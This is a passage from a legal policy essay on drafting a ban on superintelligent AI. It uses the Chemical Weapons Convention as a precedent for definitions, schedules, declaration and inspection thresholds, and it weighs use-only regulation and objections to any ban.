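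LawAI argues for this kind of structure in general, although its paper is about defining frontier models, not a ban. Congress can write a broad definition into a statute and let an agency add the technical details, which are then easier to update. But since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. So Congress would need to explicitly authorise the regulator to update the tests and the cap. It should also let the regulator use measures other than training compute, in case a new method makes compute less important.

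The combined clause would stop the largest amount of harmless work, because it prohibits everything that the model, system and activity clauses prohibit, apart from innocent breaches of the capability line. Companies would also ask for immunity from prosecution if they obeyed the activity limits. Immunity would make the law much more predictable, but it would remove the capability ban in the cases legislators added it for. As a compromise, the law could protect a company only until its tests, or an order from the regulator, showed that its AI was close to the capability line.

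### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a broad definition with detailed lists. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the treaty treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

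Under the rule about type and quantity, people can't avoid the ban just by claiming a peaceful purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the treaty, describes the rule as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent test. For example, police may use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but they can't use nerve gas to catch escaped prisoners. A spending test would play a similar role in the company clause.

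The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, the international body that carries out the treaty, states that these lists identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". So a chemist can't make a lawful weapon by slightly changing a listed poison. Drafters of a superintelligence ban could include a similar sentence, so that a company couldn't argue its system was lawful merely because it stayed below the compute cap.

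Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments must declare certain facilities as well as weapons. These include plants that make large amounts of some unlisted organic chemicals, because such plants may be able to make chemical weapons, according to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. NACWC's *Thresholds* states that a plant generally becomes open to inspection at ten times the declaration threshold. An AI law could similarly require companies to declare training runs above 10^25 operations and allow inspections above 10^26.

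The treaty's broad definition caused trouble when Congress wrote it into criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes how Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox and car door handles of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman got a minor burn on her thumb. Bond pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon and was sentenced to six years in prison, but kept her right to appeal. The appeals court upheld the conviction but said the law's wording covered "each kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America".

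The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014. According to Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014), the Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" and decided that few people would use the term for what Bond had done. It also wanted to protect the states' authority over local crime, a concern that would matter less for a billion-dollar training run. A court might similarly decide that an ordinary chatbot wasn't a precursor to superintelligence, but legislators shouldn't count on this, because "superintelligence" has a much less settled ordinary meaning than "chemical weapon".

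The most serious problem with the comparison to chemical weapons is the difference in purpose. Someone who makes nerve gas for an army intends it to hurt people. The large company may intend its model to cure diseases, but that intention won't make the model less dangerous if it escapes control. If drafters copied the treaty's exception for peaceful purposes, they would permit most of the work they wanted to prohibit. A superintelligence ban has to define the danger by capability, so it can't use the purpose test that allows a chemical in a factory but prohibits it in a bomb.

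Verification is also harder. A laboratory can identify a chemical from a sample, but nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its weights. The treaty sets its thresholds in kilograms or tonnes, whereas a single copy of the trillion-parameter model is a file of about two terabytes that people can copy at almost no cost. The treaty also requires governments to destroy or convert chemical weapons factories, but a data centre that trained an illegal model could run a hospital's software the next day, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing.

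### Regulating only uses, or banning nothing

People who would regulate only uses of AI think all five clauses intervene too early. As Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the argument, rules on uses leave developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. A business usually knows what it is using AI for, and prosecutors can prove what it did without measuring a model's capabilities. Article 5 of the EU AI Act mostly regulates uses.

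This argument is strong if the main danger is that people will misuse AI, but much weaker if it is a loss of control inside the large company, which uses its model only for research.

Others oppose any ban. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on whether AI could have legal personality, argues that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive the work underground or abroad. If so, a ban would stop the companies most willing to obey the law and leave the work to less careful ones. Schlangen's objection to punishing people before any harm occurs also applies to all five clauses.

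American senators who opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention made a similar argument in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service, they predicted that, apart from the United States and its allies, no country pursuing chemical weapons would obey the treaty. Member countries have nevertheless declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and the treaty requires them to destroy all of it. A prohibition can therefore achieve a lot even if some governments cheat. But the objection is stronger for superintelligence, because a single violation might cause the disaster.

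A ban is harder to enforce when the work is easier to hide. The large company's training run would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for about nine months, which would be difficult to do in secret but possible in a country that didn't enforce the ban. The outside team could hide much more easily, because it needs only downloaded files and enough rented chips to run them.
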